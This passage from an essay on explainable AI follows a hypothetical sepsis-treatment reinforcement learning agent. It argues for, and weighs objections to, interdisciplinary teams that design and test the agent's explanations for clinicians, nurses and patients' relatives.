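Next, a cognitive psychologist and the intensive-care doctors choose the information. They can't use a lookup table for this because, as Vermeire and colleagues explain, one property of a method can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. The team also has to decide which wishes to grant. The manager would like explanations that make doctors accept more of the agent's advice. Langer and colleagues propose that ethicists and lawyers judge whether such a wish is justified. Here, the ethicists and lawyers replace it with the better goal of having doctors accept good advice and reject bad advice.

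The doctors would also like to see similar earlier patients. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop thought privacy law made explanations based on training data unlikely in healthcare, so the team shows only how many similar patients the agent learned from. That number also gives a rough idea of how far to trust the recommendation. A workshop participant from a healthcare organisation said clinicians need to know how confident a system is, particularly about rare diseases. Without the psychologist and the doctors, the screen would probably show everything the software can compute.

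Computer scientists lead the work of building the agent, and they can tell the others what information it cannot supply. For example, the nurse's question about the next dose depends on how the patient will respond, which a model-free agent does not predict. The team has to add a separate prediction model or leave the question unanswered. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend that domain experts, in this case the doctors, give feedback during training and later help decide whether the agent is ready for use.

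At this point the team fills in the scoresheet. Winikoff and colleagues ask assessors to identify the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable risks first, because judging whether information is adequate requires knowing what it is for. Assessors then state how reliable the explanations are and why. One way to check reliability is to look for two cases where the agent acts differently even though its explanation mentions only what they have in common. If the agent's stated reason for giving one patient the vasopressor is "four litres of fluid", but it recommends more fluid for another patient who has also had four litres, the explanation has left something out.

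An experimental psychologist leads the test with a human factors specialist, who runs the simulator. Thirty doctors each treat 16 simulated patients. The agent's advice is unsafe for four of the patients and safe for the other twelve. Half of the doctors see only the recommendation, and the other half also see the chart.

| | Unsafe advice rejected | Safe advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 60% (2.4 of 4) | 20% (2.4 of 12) |
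| Recommendation and chart | 75% (3.0 of 4) | 30% (3.6 of 12) |

A team without a psychologist might have run a satisfaction survey or reported only the left-hand column. With the chart, a doctor rejects 0.6 more unsafe recommendations and 1.2 more safe ones for every 16 patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the intensive-care doctors should judge that.

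When the psychologist asks some of the doctors to think aloud, they show that they take any negative bar as a warning against the drug. They are looking only at the recommended treatment and don't see that fluid has negative bars too. The team redraws the chart to show the differences between the two treatments and tests it again. The doctors also think that the agent gives too much weight to fluid overload. A new chart can't fix that, so the engineers and the doctors change the reward function and retrain the agent. This changes all the bars, so someone has to repeat the earlier checks. A requirements engineer, whose job is to keep track of what each group needs from a system, coordinates these revisions. Otherwise the designers may spend months changing the display to fix a fault in the agent.

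The daughter may never see a screen. Langer and colleagues suggest that a person can act as a go-between, using the system's explanations to help someone else understand it. A nurse could do this, but only after understanding the advice well enough to answer questions. The team should therefore test the nurse first and then the daughter. The planning group at Dagstuhl proposed a test called "teach-back", in which people show that they have understood something by explaining it to others. Finding enough go-betweens may be difficult. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop said that clinicians sometimes have no time to learn how a model works and where it fails, and they imagined a new profession trained in both medicine and machine learning.

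### Objections to joint work

Findings about how people explain things to each other may not apply to machines. A colleague who says "I wanted to spare her kidneys" is reporting an aim, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has only a reward function. People are also an unreliable model to copy because, as the cognitive science group at Dagstuhl pointed out, someone can justify a choice well even when the justification doesn't match what they chose.

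This objection is stronger against some findings than others. People still receive the agent's explanations, so research on how people take in information should largely carry over. Research on how people produce explanations is a less certain guide, because the agent makes its decisions differently. Baier and colleagues similarly hold that replicating human explanation need not be the goal, but that it is important to know how people absorb information. Miller, who did much to bring the social sciences into the field, also says that researchers must at some point validate their methods on data about human behaviour.

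Collaboration is also slow. Hummel and colleagues took ten months, although meetings filled only a small part of that time. They held a one-day session in March 2024 and a second workshop six months later, then finished their analysis in six weekly meetings that ended in January 2025. A company that updates its agent every few weeks could find the explanation out of date before its lawyers and engineers had agreed on it. Hummel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing explanation methods that still work after the underlying network changes. In reinforcement learning, rushing can also take longer overall, because a team that discovers a missing reward type after training has to train the agent again.

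The most serious objection to Puiutta and Veith's conclusion is that testing explanations on users might be enough. A company could build several versions, try them on doctors and keep the best one, without knowing anything about Grice or Dennett. This is reasonable for some products. Engineers who build a debugging tool for other engineers work near their users and can measure how many bugs those users find.

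Testing alone would leave gaps for the sepsis agent. It can identify the best of the available explanations, but somebody has to think of them first. Contrastive causal chains, for example, came partly from Miller's reading of psychology. Somebody also has to decide what to measure. If the team never suspects that doctors draw false conclusions from an omission, it won't ask about them. Tests with doctors also wouldn't establish the hospital's obligations to a patient under the AI Act.

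But a team can often get this knowledge from books. Miller, who works in a school of computing, says that drawing on the social sciences has been useful for the lab there. This supports the claim that other disciplines hold useful knowledge, but weakens the argument that teams should therefore be interdisciplinary. Reading takes less effort than collaboration and may be enough for well-established findings. It works less well when the problem is local, such as how nurses on a particular ward record fluids, or when a legal question has no settled answer.

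There is much less direct evidence that mixed teams produce better explanations. Bhatt and colleagues report what participants recommended, and Langer and colleagues illustrate their guidance with hypothetical scenarios. When Winikoff and colleagues published their scoresheet, only they had used it. Hummel and colleagues worked on a real tool, but they report no test of its explanations with clinicians. They chose a heat map of the five features that most affected a prediction. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, showing a list of five features with the recommendation had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation alone. The heat map is a different display and may do better, but the range of expertise behind it doesn't guarantee that it will.

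A fair comparison would give the same trained agent, budget and deadline to several mixed teams and several teams of computer scientists, and let all of them test their work on users. Independent researchers would then test the explanations on doctors, relatives and regulators who had not worked with any of the teams. Such a study would be expensive because each team would yield only one result. A cheaper study could test contributions separately, for example by comparing explanations before and after a linguist checked them for misleading omissions.
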